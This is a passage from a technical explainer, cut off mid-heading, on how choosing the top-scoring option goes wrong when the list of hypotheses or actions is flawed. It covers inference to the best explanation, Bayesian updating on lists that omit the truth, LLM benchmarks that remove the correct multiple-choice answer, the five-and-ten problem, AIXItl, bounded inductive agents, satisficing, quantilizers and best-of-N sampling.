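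Davey's own answer is to restrict when the inference applies. He distinguishes two kinds of bad list. The first results from carelessness, as when someone with two flatmates finds a mess in the kitchen and, angry with one of them, never thinks of the other. A moment's calm reflection would have put the other flatmate on the list. The second kind is still bad after a careful search. Davey imagines investigators who look for Bigfoot in a forest whose wildlife nobody understands. After many searches, day and night and with hidden cameras, the best available explanation for finding nothing is that Bigfoot isn't there. But they know so little about the forest that the next discovery might make another explanation equally good.

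Under Davey's final rule, a person may believe a hypothesis if they are justified in believing both of the following:

- it is the best of all the explanations that are easily available, including those they could find by asking an expert or thinking for longer
- it would remain the best if scientific inquiry freely continued.

Careless lists fail the first condition, and the Bigfoot list fails the second. Davey thinks scientists can sometimes meet both. Newton's law of gravitation passed risky tests, such as predicting an unseen planet, Neptune, and his explanation of the planets' orbits survived as an approximation within Einstein's theory.

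He also borrows the concept of a *severe test* from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. This is a test that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. One such test can therefore count against rivals that nobody has thought of. In Mayo's example, a detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without examining each one. Jean Perrin observed that tiny particles suspended in a liquid jittered without any coordination. Any cause outside the liquid would have moved them in a coordinated way, so he ruled out all outside causes. The delivery company's proof that no route can be shorter than 92 km worked in the same way.

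The rule avoids bad lists, but it requires most of what van Fraassen said was missing. A person who knows that no better explanation will ever turn up already has strong grounds for thinking that the truth is on the list. Davey raises the similar worry that comparing a hypothesis with its rivals may be redundant if a severe test supports it directly, but he leaves that question open.

The second condition also implies that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, the hypothesis that Bigfoot never lived there would become easier to believe, because no new evidence could displace it. Davey accepts this because inquiry would have reached a natural stopping point. But the asteroid would give no information about what had lived in the forest, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the probability that Bigfoot had lived there.

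### Why more evidence does not cure a bad list

Collecting more data can make a false winner look certain. Suppose a coin is fair, but a program considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads with probability 0.3, or with probability 0.6. The program sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds in favour of 0.6 are now:

(0.6/0.3)^50 × (0.4/0.7)^50 = (8/7)^50 ≈ 794 to 1

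The program gives 0.6 a probability of 99.87%, although 0.6 is false. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favor of 0.6 rise to about 10^29 to 1. The arithmetic is correct, because 0.6 fits the tosses far better than 0.3.

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk proved a general theorem about such cases. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution that isn't on the list. Under certain technical conditions, the probability concentrates on whichever listed hypotheses have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This is the measure described earlier, with the true distribution in place of the new model and the hypothesis in place of the base model. For the fair coin:

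- divergence of 0.6 = ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204
- divergence of 0.3 = ½ ln(0.5/0.3) + ½ ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.0872

Each toss shifts the logarithm of the odds towards 0.6 by an average of 0.0668, the difference between the two divergences. Over 100 tosses the shift averages 6.68, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 794. By the law of large numbers, the total keeps growing in favour of 0.6 as the tosses continue. The true hypothesis would win if it were on the list, because its divergence would be zero, but when it is missing, the closest hypothesis on the list wins instead.

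The closest hypothesis in this sense may not be the most useful. If a hypothesis gives an event zero probability and the event ever occurs, its divergence is infinite, so a single occurrence eliminates it even if its other predictions were excellent.

When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, chance can lead the program to assign nearly all the probability to one of them instead of settling on 50% for each. Suppose it compares 0.4 with 0.6 for the same fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, 5,050 heads would be an unremarkable result, but it would give odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for 0.6. With 4,950 heads, the odds would be the same for 0.4.

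However, more data can expose the bad list if someone checks the winner against the data instead of against its rivals. Suppose the winning hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Getting 50 heads in 100 tosses would be suspicious, because such a coin gives 50 or fewer only about 3% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, 500 heads would be more than six standard deviations below the predicted 600. The check works here because the hypothesis makes a precise prediction. It would not catch a false theory that fit all the data collected so far.

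### What a catch-all can and cannot do

A *catch-all* is the hypothesis that none of the other hypotheses on the list is true. Adding one guarantees that the list contains a true statement. But to update the catch-all's probability, the program needs a value for how likely the data would be if the catch-all were true, and "none of the above" doesn't provide one by itself.

For a coin, someone can add a catch-all hypothesis in which every other bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose the program starts with a probability of 10% for this catch-all and 45% for each listed hypothesis.

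| Result | P(0.6), no catch-all | P(0.6), with catch-all | P(catch-all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heads in 100 | 99.87% | 82% | 18% |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

With the catch-all, more data corrects the mistake, but only because the catch-all's spread of biases includes 0.5. If the designer had assumed that any unlisted coin lands heads at least 90% of the time, the catch-all would fit an equal number of heads and tails far worse than 0.6 does. Further tosses would then make the program more confident in 0.6, by Berk's theorem.

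Scientists usually can't describe the theories they haven't thought of, so they can't calculate how well a catch-all fits the evidence. This is also why Lipton's comparison between a burglary and its denial fails. One alternative is to set the catch-all's probability by judgement or from past cases and leave it fixed. The listed hypotheses then share the remaining probability, as they did in the calculation that gave 0.36. The catch-all's probability doesn't affect the odds between them, so 794 to 1 is still correct for 0.6 against 0.3.

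Picking the most probable option from a list with a catch-all can also mislead. If ten specific hypotheses have a probability of 7% each and the catch-all has 30%, the catch-all ranks first because it combines many possibilities, even though there is a 70% chance that one of the ten is true. When the catch-all is correct, it still doesn't supply an explanation, so the user learns to look for new hypotheses but not where to look.

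### Missing hypotheses and missing actions

Leaving the best action off a list usually does less damage than leaving out the true hypothesis, because the listed actions are still as good as they were, whereas the listed hypotheses are all false. The delivery robot that doesn't know about the lift can still deliver the mail by the longer route, and it loses only the difference between the two routes.

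The exception is a list on which every action is harmful. Suppose a patient's illness will clear up by itself, and a program can choose only between two drugs whose side effects give them true values of −2 and −5. Argmax picks the first, which leaves the patient worse off than no treatment would. A designer can often prevent this by adding "do nothing" to the list. Unlike a catch-all hypothesis, "do nothing" is a specific course of action, so the program can estimate its consequences. Doing nothing can also cause harm, such as when a building is on fire.

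A complete list of actions doesn't help much if the scores come from a bad list of hypotheses. Suppose the program that saw 50 heads in 100 tosses can accept or decline a bet that wins 80 cents on heads and loses a dollar on tails. It assigns nearly all its probability to a 0.6 chance of heads, so it calculates an expected gain of 8 cents and accepts. But the coin is fair, so the bet loses 10 cents on average. The program could have declined, but it scored accepting higher because its hypotheses didn't include a fair coin.

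Dellsén defends part of the inference by distinguishing believing from acting. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he suggests that the best available explanation deserves to guide further research as a working hypothesis. Choosing what to investigate is an action, and a false hypothesis can be worth investigating if the tests reveal something new. Dellsén's claim that a researcher can do no better than to follow the best available explanation seems too strong when coverage is low. If there is a 60% chance that the truth is not on the list, looking for new explanations may be a better use of time than testing the current favourite again.

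### Multiple-choice tests without a right answer

Researchers have removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions to test whether AI models notice that it is missing. People find such questions hard too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

Tam and colleagues tested 28 language models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and let them reason step by step. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer, scores typically fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer instead, scores stayed close to normal, so the phrase alone didn't cause the drop.

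The falls were far larger in business ethics than in mathematics in both sets of figures the paper gives. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a maths problem first and then check whether its answer is listed, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with one another, and one of them will always look best.

Some of the fall may come from faulty questions. Removing the best answer can make the second best acceptable, as when "a fetus" is removed and "an embryo" remains. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions. They report that people agreed with its judgements on 72.4% of a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The two figures can't both be right, because kappa corrects agreement for chance and can't exceed the raw rate.

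A model may also choose a wrong option because it never knew the right one. Kim and Jung (2026) addressed both problems in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They started with 1,237 ten-option maths questions and removed 119 that had doubtful labels or a second acceptable answer. They then separately analysed the questions each model had solved in all three runs with the right answer listed. In the main test, the prompt offered 4 points for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for replying "ABSTAIN", and told the model to abstain if no choice was correct.

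| Model | Accuracy with right answer listed | Chose a wrong option after removal | Same, on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
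| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

When the right answer was removed, the models chose a wrong option between 9% and 46% of the time, even on questions they had always solved before. The GPT-5 and Gemini models ran with low reasoning effort, so they may be able to do better than these figures suggest. Only 77% of Qwen3-8B's responses in this test were complete and readable enough to count. Kim and Jung also tested two of the models on 340 questions from a wider range of subjects, and both did much worse. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 40.3%.

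The wording of the prompt mattered more than the size of the penalty. Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 made little difference. But when the prompt gave Gemini-3.0-Flash only the scoring rule and told it to maximise its expected score, it chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had always solved, up from 9%. Telling it to abstain if unsure did no better, at 33%.

Judged by the scoring rule alone, guessing isn't necessarily a mistake. With 4 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. Choosing the option nearest to a model's own answer could be reasonable if its working may contain an error and the list is assumed to include the right answer. Abstaining is clearly best only for someone who knows that the right answer has been removed from the list.

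In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that differ in what they allow a model to answer. They tested 13 models that answer questions about videos, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models, each on one or both of two benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of lists that any model rejected.

| What the prompt allowed | Video-MME | EgoSchema |
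|---|---|---|
| Only the letter of a listed option | 0–2.4% | 0–1.6% |
| "None of the above" as one of the options | 7.9–40.9% | 3.2–60.6% |
| Replying "None of the above" if no option was correct | 1.1–61.7% | 1.6–52.6% |

The first row reflects obedience as much as understanding, because the prompt asked for an option's letter and gave the models no way to object. The 61.7% in the last row came from Qwen2.5-Omni, which often continued its answers with invented conversations, so Wang and colleagues advise caution about that figure. The rates are low partly because the models didn't always know the right answer; they answered only 52–79% of the original questions correctly. On Video-MME, models were more likely to choose "None of the above" when they had answered the original question correctly, but the connection was weak. Showing the models more frames from each video raised their accuracy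 but made them reject fewer of the lists that lacked the right answer.

The plausibility of the wrong options also matters. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three *decision models*, which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. The tasks were choosing software tools (MetaTool), finding passages that answer a question (HotpotQA) and identifying which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were violated in a case (ECtHR). Some lists had unrelated wrong choices, while others kept the original wrong choices. In each list below, "none of the above" was the only correct choice.

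| List | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, unrelated choices | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, unrelated choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, original wrong choices | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| ECtHR, original wrong choices | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The models almost always rejected the easy lists and seldom rejected the legal ones. The legal result comes from 153 cases in which no listed article had been violated, and the court's decision may not be obvious from a summary of the facts. Luna's figures cover only the lists it answered. It refused 46% of the lists of unrelated choices, which is arguably sensible when nothing on the list fits.

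When every choice was wrong and the list had no "none of the above", the models' average confidence in their top choice was still between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the task. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so all of the probability went to wrong choices. Good calibration on ordinary lists did not prevent this overconfidence. On legal cases with exactly one violated article, Liquid d1's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 1 percentage point on average, but on cases with no violation, its average confidence was 0.87.

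This kind of confidence is the winner's share in van Fraassen's calculation, so a user still has to multiply it by the chance that the list contains a right answer. In the legal dataset, 847 of the 1,000 cases had at least one violated article. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether a case has a violated article, a top choice with a confidence of 0.87 has about a 0.74 chance of being correct (0.87 × 0.847).

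Asking models to check each option in turn helps, but it has drawbacks. When Wang and colleagues did this, Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" on 48% of the bad lists, up from 17%. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67% to 64%, and its average response grew from 8 tokens to more than 1,000.

Training can also help, but it may make a model reject lists that contain the right answer. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of correct and incorrect responses to questions, some of which had no right answer among the options. Its score rose from 29% to 58% when "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64% to 55% when the phrase was one of the wrong options. Whether such training is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the right answer will be missing from the list.

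## How can an agent score actions it will not take?

Even when the best action is on the list, an agent may never learn that it is the best. An agent that compares five actions and takes one finds out how good that one is, but doesn't test its scores for the other four. It tends to take an action it overrates and discover the mistake, but it can go on underrating an action forever because it tends to avoid it. The Q-learning robot in the earlier example could have kept undervaluing the left turn if it had always taken the action with the highest value.

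A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if the agent did something else. Counterfactuals become much harder to judge when the agent reasons about its own program, because it may be able to work out in advance what it will do.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties faced by agents that are part of the world they reason about. In its central example, an agent that only wants money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The example goes back to Fallenstein's 2013 technical note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, which built on work by Vladimir Slepnev, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others.

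Calculating an action's expected utility requires the probability of each outcome given that action. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows that it will take the $5 bill. The probability that it takes the $10 bill is then zero, so the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 bill is 0/0, and that action has no score.

Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that uses proofs. One program represents the universe and pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. The agent knows this program and its own, and it follows three steps:

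1. Spend a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten pays more. This is because, in logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So when the agent takes the five, every statement that begins "if I take the ten" is true, including "if I take the ten, I get nothing". Logicians call such statements *vacuously true*.

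Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it, or another proof in which x is greater than y, and the agent will take the five.
2. The universe will then pay 5, so the first half of P will be true.
3. The agent will not have taken the ten, so the second half will be vacuously true.
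4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

These steps don't yet prove P, because they assume that a proof exists. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to systems that can reason about their own proofs. It states that if such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent can therefore prove P, and it takes the five.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but this agent stops searching after a fixed time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

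Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof "spurious", although it contains no mistake. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from a malicious source, confirms that it is valid, and takes the action that is best according to the proof. Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the claim about the other action is true only as a result of the agent acting on the proof.

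### Objections and repairs

One reply, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that an agent programmed to look for one particular statement isn't really trying to maximise its reward. Demski and Garrabrant concede that their example is slightly rigged, since finding a proof can only make the agent take the five. A fairer agent would search from the shortest proof upwards, accept the first one about both actions, and take whichever action it shows to be better. In this simple universe it would take the ten, because the honest proof is very short. But if the universe were a more complicated program with the same payoffs, the honest proof would be longer while the spurious one would hardly change, so the agent would find the spurious proof first.

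Making an agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour often doesn't give it useful scores for actions it almost never takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning whenever it did so. Its score for going right therefore measures the effects of damaged circuits.

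Another proposal, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, has the agent reason about copies of itself, each of which takes a different action in the current decision, whatever its program would have chosen. This restores a meaningful comparison, but only by treating the choice as coming from outside the program.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent score each action by the highest lower bound it can prove on that action's reward. The ten then scores at least 10. If the agent proved that it won't take the ten, it could also prove any claim about what happens if it does, including "I get at least a million". The ten's score would then rise, and the agent would take it.

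Such repairs work when the agent can prove what each action would yield. In the comments on Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), one commenter accepts that proofs can solve the five-and-ten problem but says the interesting cases are harder decisions, where the agent has to generalise from experience. Agents that rely on proofs also have other problems, such as Troll Bridge, a puzzle discussed in Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, in which Löb's theorem leads an agent to refuse to cross a safe bridge.

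Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that the standard account of choice assumes a function from actions to outcomes, and that nobody has explained how an agent inside the world could obtain one. They don't expect real AI systems to leave ten-dollar bills on the table.

### Forced exploration

An agent that learns from experience instead of proofs can have the same problem. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that an agent that learns well will learn the value of its own policy. It may still know nothing about the policies it doesn't follow.

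Garrabrant's post shows how a bad score can persist. His agent gets its probabilities from a *logical inductor*, which works like a market where traders bet on whether statements are true. Suppose a trader with most of the money bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. Because of the price of this bet, the agent takes the five. The bet is void because the agent didn't take the ten, so the trader keeps its money and can make the same bet in the next round.

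The standard remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally acts at random, as Q-learning agents do. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the ten, and the agent learns to take the ten almost every time. If the agent still takes the five in 1% of rounds, its average reward is $9.95, only five cents less than if it always took the ten. But if a wrong action wrecks a robot worth $100,000, taking that action 1% of the time costs an average of $1,000 per decision.

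The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore the results when making ordinary decisions.

Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but an agent that steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

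Garrabrant gives a similar case in which a predictor offers an agent a large reward if it expects the agent to take the five. Suppose the reward is $100, and the predictor knows the agent's usual choice but not when the agent will explore.

| Usual choice | Reward for usual choice | Reward when exploring the other bill |
|---|---|---|
| Five | $105 | $110 |
| Ten | $10 | $5 |

If the agent usually takes the five, the ten looks $5 better when it explores, so it switches. The predictor then expects the ten and stops paying the $100. When the agent explores now, the five looks worse, so it stays with the ten and earns $10 instead of $105. All the scores it learned were accurate for a single unexpected choice.

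*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that agents that learn action values, as in Q-learning, can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions are the best available given that the agent follows it. Always taking the five is not ratifiable here, because taking the ten would then pay more. The paper also proves that a ratifiable policy always exists in its setting, but that an agent sometimes cannot settle on one.

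Another approach is to score whole policies, which would compare $105 for always taking the five with $10 for always taking the ten. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent for small problems of this kind. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across the possibilities it considers.

### AIXItl and programs that rate themselves

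AIXItl, Marcus Hutter's computable version of AIXI, scores programs without trying them. Hutter first described the idea in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Each program has a limited running time (t) and length (l). It outputs a recommended action and a score, which is its estimate of the total reward the agent would earn if the program controlled it from then on.

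A program could win simply by giving itself an enormous rating, so AIXItl admits only those with a proof that they never overrate themselves. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets out the procedure:

1. Generate every possible string up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs. If one takes longer than t, set its rating to zero.
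4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest rating.

The standard for "overrating" is the program's expected reward under AIXI's initial weights for the possible environments. For example:

| Program | Self-rating | Expected reward | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7 | 9 | yes |
| G | 6 | 20 | yes |
| H | 12 | 4 | no |

AIXItl follows F. F's expected reward must be at least 7, so its winning score is not inflated the way noisy scores are. But a program may underrate itself, so AIXItl passes over G, which is much better. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but be unable to justify a high rating in the time allowed, and that others may never overrate themselves but have no short proof of this.

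The guarantee also depends on good initial weights, as AIXI does, and assumes that the winning program stays in control. But AIXItl chooses a program again in every cycle. If F later gave itself a very low rating, a worse program could replace it before it had earned the reward it predicted. Hutter also notes that each program has to continue strategies that others began, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

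AIXItl avoids the five-and-ten problem because its own code is not part of the world it models, so it can calculate what each program would earn. That assumption fails for an agent that is part of its world, so this approach does not solve the problem for such an agent.

The computation is also far too large for any real computer. The time per cycle grows in proportion to t × 2^l. A program length limit of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, allows roughly 10^30 programs. A computer that ran a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. The initial search for proofs would take even longer, since the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

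### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids scoring untaken actions. Its agent faces a series of decisions, and the theory defines a reward, between 0 and 1, only for the action the agent takes in each decision.

The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates its own reward. To count as rational, it must meet two conditions:

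- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among hypotheses. Each has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and influence.

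In the five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the ten gives a reward of 1. One hypothesis recommends the five, falsely promises a reward of 0.9, and starts with 0.8. Another recommends the ten, correctly promises a reward of 1, and starts with 0.6.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | five | 0.5 |
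| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | ten | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | ten | 1 |

The first hypothesis loses 0.3 in round 1 because of its false promise, and the agent takes the ten in every later round. A hypothesis can bid only for the action it recommends, so claiming that the ten pays nothing has no effect in this auction. To keep rejecting the ten, the agent would have to take it repeatedly and find that it paid less than promised.

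The method also handles a problem that no agent with perfect knowledge of its own choices can solve. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows it will choose the safe option should prefer the risky one, but if it chooses the risky one, it gets nothing. The auction settles on the safe option because taking it always yields 0.5, while taking the risky option always yields 0.

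Promises are also a fairer way to compare policies than average rewards. Suppose policy A always picks the larger of two numbers as its reward and policy B picks the smaller. The agent tests A when the numbers are 0.2 and 0.4, and B when they are 0.6 and 0.9. B earns 0.6 and A earns 0.4, although A would earn more than B in every round. If each policy promises what it will earn, A promises 0.9 in the second case, and the agent cannot keep rejecting A's promises because A always keeps them.

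Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always yields at least a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will eventually reach at least that amount. A similar result covers unpredictable rewards. For example, an agent that bets on remote binary digits of pi, which it has no time to calculate, learns to value each one at 0.5.

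These guarantees hold only in the limit, and getting close to it can take a very long time. Hypotheses start with no money, so the auction gives each one a small allowance every round. In one example from the paper, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's average overestimate can't exceed the average total allowance per round, which is about 0.012 over the first 1,000 rounds. But if the first hypothesis to recommend the ten is number 10, and the others bid 0.5 for the five, number 10 would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough to outbid them.

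An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the theory and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but it raises the limit on the average overestimate over 1,000 rounds to about 0.10. The designer therefore has to choose between faster testing and more reliable estimates.

By design, the agent also learns to maximise only the reward for the current decision and ignores the effects on later ones. Unlike AIXItl, it needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

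### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced exploration | Realistic scores for actions taken unexpectedly | After enough similar decisions | Keeps taking bad actions |
| AIXItl | The chosen program's expected reward is at least its rating | From the first action, once setup is complete | Impossible amounts of computation |
| Bounded inductive agent | An average reward at least as high as any easily identified option reliably pays | In the limit | Possibly very slow learning |

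Random exploration can also support a guarantee of low regret, where regret is how much more the agent would have earned by taking the best action instead of the one it took. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can favour the wrong behaviour. In their example, an agent that always takes action 1 earns 0.75, but action 2 would have paid 1, so its regret is 0.25. If it always takes action 2, both actions pay 0.25, so it has no regret but earns a third as much. To minimise regret, the agent would have to always take action 2, even though it would earn less.

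Oesterheld and colleagues' agent does better when a predictor foresees all its choices, including its tests. In the example with the $100 reward, taking the $5 would then always pay $105, and the agent would eventually earn at least that much on average. This guarantee would not apply if the predictor couldn't foresee the tests.

Exploration and the auction both work only if the agent can recover from bad choices. An agent may have to test a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for driving off a cliff, and a long-run average doesn't help if the first test destroys the agent. AIXItl is the only one of the three with a guarantee for a single irreversible decision, but nobody can run it in practice.

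## Is there a better rule than taking the highest score?

When scores contain mistakes, taking the highest score favors options that were mistakenly scored too high. Other rules accept a lower score in return for some protection against these mistakes. Each requires the designer to know something that isn't needed to take the highest score, such as how often a randomly drawn option does harm.

### Satisficing

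In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely look for the best option. They set a standard, examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it. He called this *satisficing*.

This rule stops at the first option that scores above a threshold, so it saves effort and doesn't get worse as the list gets longer. But it still favours overestimates, because an error can lift a poor option over the threshold or keep a good one below it.

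Suppose again that true values and errors are independent and normal, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the system accepts the first option scoring at least 2. About 8% of options pass, so the system examines about 13 on average. The accepted option has an average score of 2.6 but an average true value of only 1.3, and about 18% of accepted options have a true value of 2 or more.

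A designer can correct the threshold by accounting for shrinkage. In this example, an option needs a score of 4 for its expected true value to be 2. Only about one option in 430 scores that high, so the correction makes the search more than 30 times as long. The designer also has to decide what happens if no option passes.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more cautious rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). It starts from a *base distribution*, a source of options that the designer considers fairly safe to draw from, such as the actions people take in the same situation. A quantilizer ranks these options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random from that part. With q at 1%, it picks at random from the highest-scoring 1% of what people would do.

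The random draw limits the harm. Let b(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution, and let h(a) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer gives each option in the top fraction a probability of b(a)/q and every other option a probability of 0. No option's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q, and:

expected harm = Σ P(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

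If a random draw from the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous option scores in the top 1%. The limit doesn't depend on the score, so it holds however wrong the score is.

The same inequality limits the benefits. If the base distribution produces a brilliant plan once in a million draws, the quantilizer produces it at most once in 10,000.

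The bound also depends on the quality of the base distribution. If the true rate of disaster is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the limit at q = 1% is 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million test draws without a disaster. Records of human behaviour can also mislead, because people act in circumstances that a program may not share. A clerk may safely type a risky command because a colleague reviews it before it runs, whereas a program may run it immediately.

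Repeated use weakens the guarantee. If the risk of disaster is up to one in 10,000 per decision, a system that makes 10,000 decisions could cause one disaster on average. Choosing each step of a plan separately weakens it more, because with q = 10% at each of ten steps, the probability of a particular harmful sequence can rise by a factor of 10 at every step, or 10 billion in all. Drawing whole plans from the top 10% keeps the factor at 10, but it requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

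Satisficing has a similar bound if the options are drawn at random from the base distribution. When 8% of them pass, the rule makes no option more than about 13 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The bound no longer holds if a program searches for options that pass, because the first one it finds is not a random draw.

### Drawing from the top of a sample

Nobody can rank every text that a language model might write, but a system can draw N answers, keep the top N/M by score and return one of those at random. Sriraman and Block propose this rule. It is effectively a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they don't call it that. It raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of M, while best-of-N can raise it by a factor of N.

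| Rule | Answers drawn | Largest rise in any answer's probability | Chance of outscoring a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100 | 100 times | 99.0% |
| Best-of-N | 10,000 | 10,000 times | 99.99% |
| Random from top 1% | 1,000 | 100 times | 99.5% |
| Random from top 1% | 10,000 | 100 times | 99.5% |

Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a 1% quantilizer. The quantilizer gets a slightly higher score under that limit but needs more samples.

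Sriraman and Block judge a rule by its *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the share of pairs of base-model answers that it puts in the wrong order, with ties counting half. Compared with a better model, the loss in win rate is then at most:

constant × [E + M × ε + 1/N]

Here E measures how much of the better model's probability exceeds M times the base model's. If E is zero, M is 20 and ε is 0.1%, the bracket is 0.02 + 1/N, so drawing more answers only reduces it. In the matching bound for best-of-N, N replaces M in the error term, so that term grows with every extra answer.

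They also prove that best-of-N comes close to the best possible win rate if the designer chooses N well, and they expect it to remain the usual method where a decline at large N is not a concern. Huang and colleagues judge best-of-N less favourably because they measure average true value instead. Suppose a system's answers beat the base model's 99% of the time and cause a disaster the other 1%. Its win rate is 99% however severe the disaster is. Win rate is therefore a reasonable way to compare essays but a poor way to judge a system that controls a robot.

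### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

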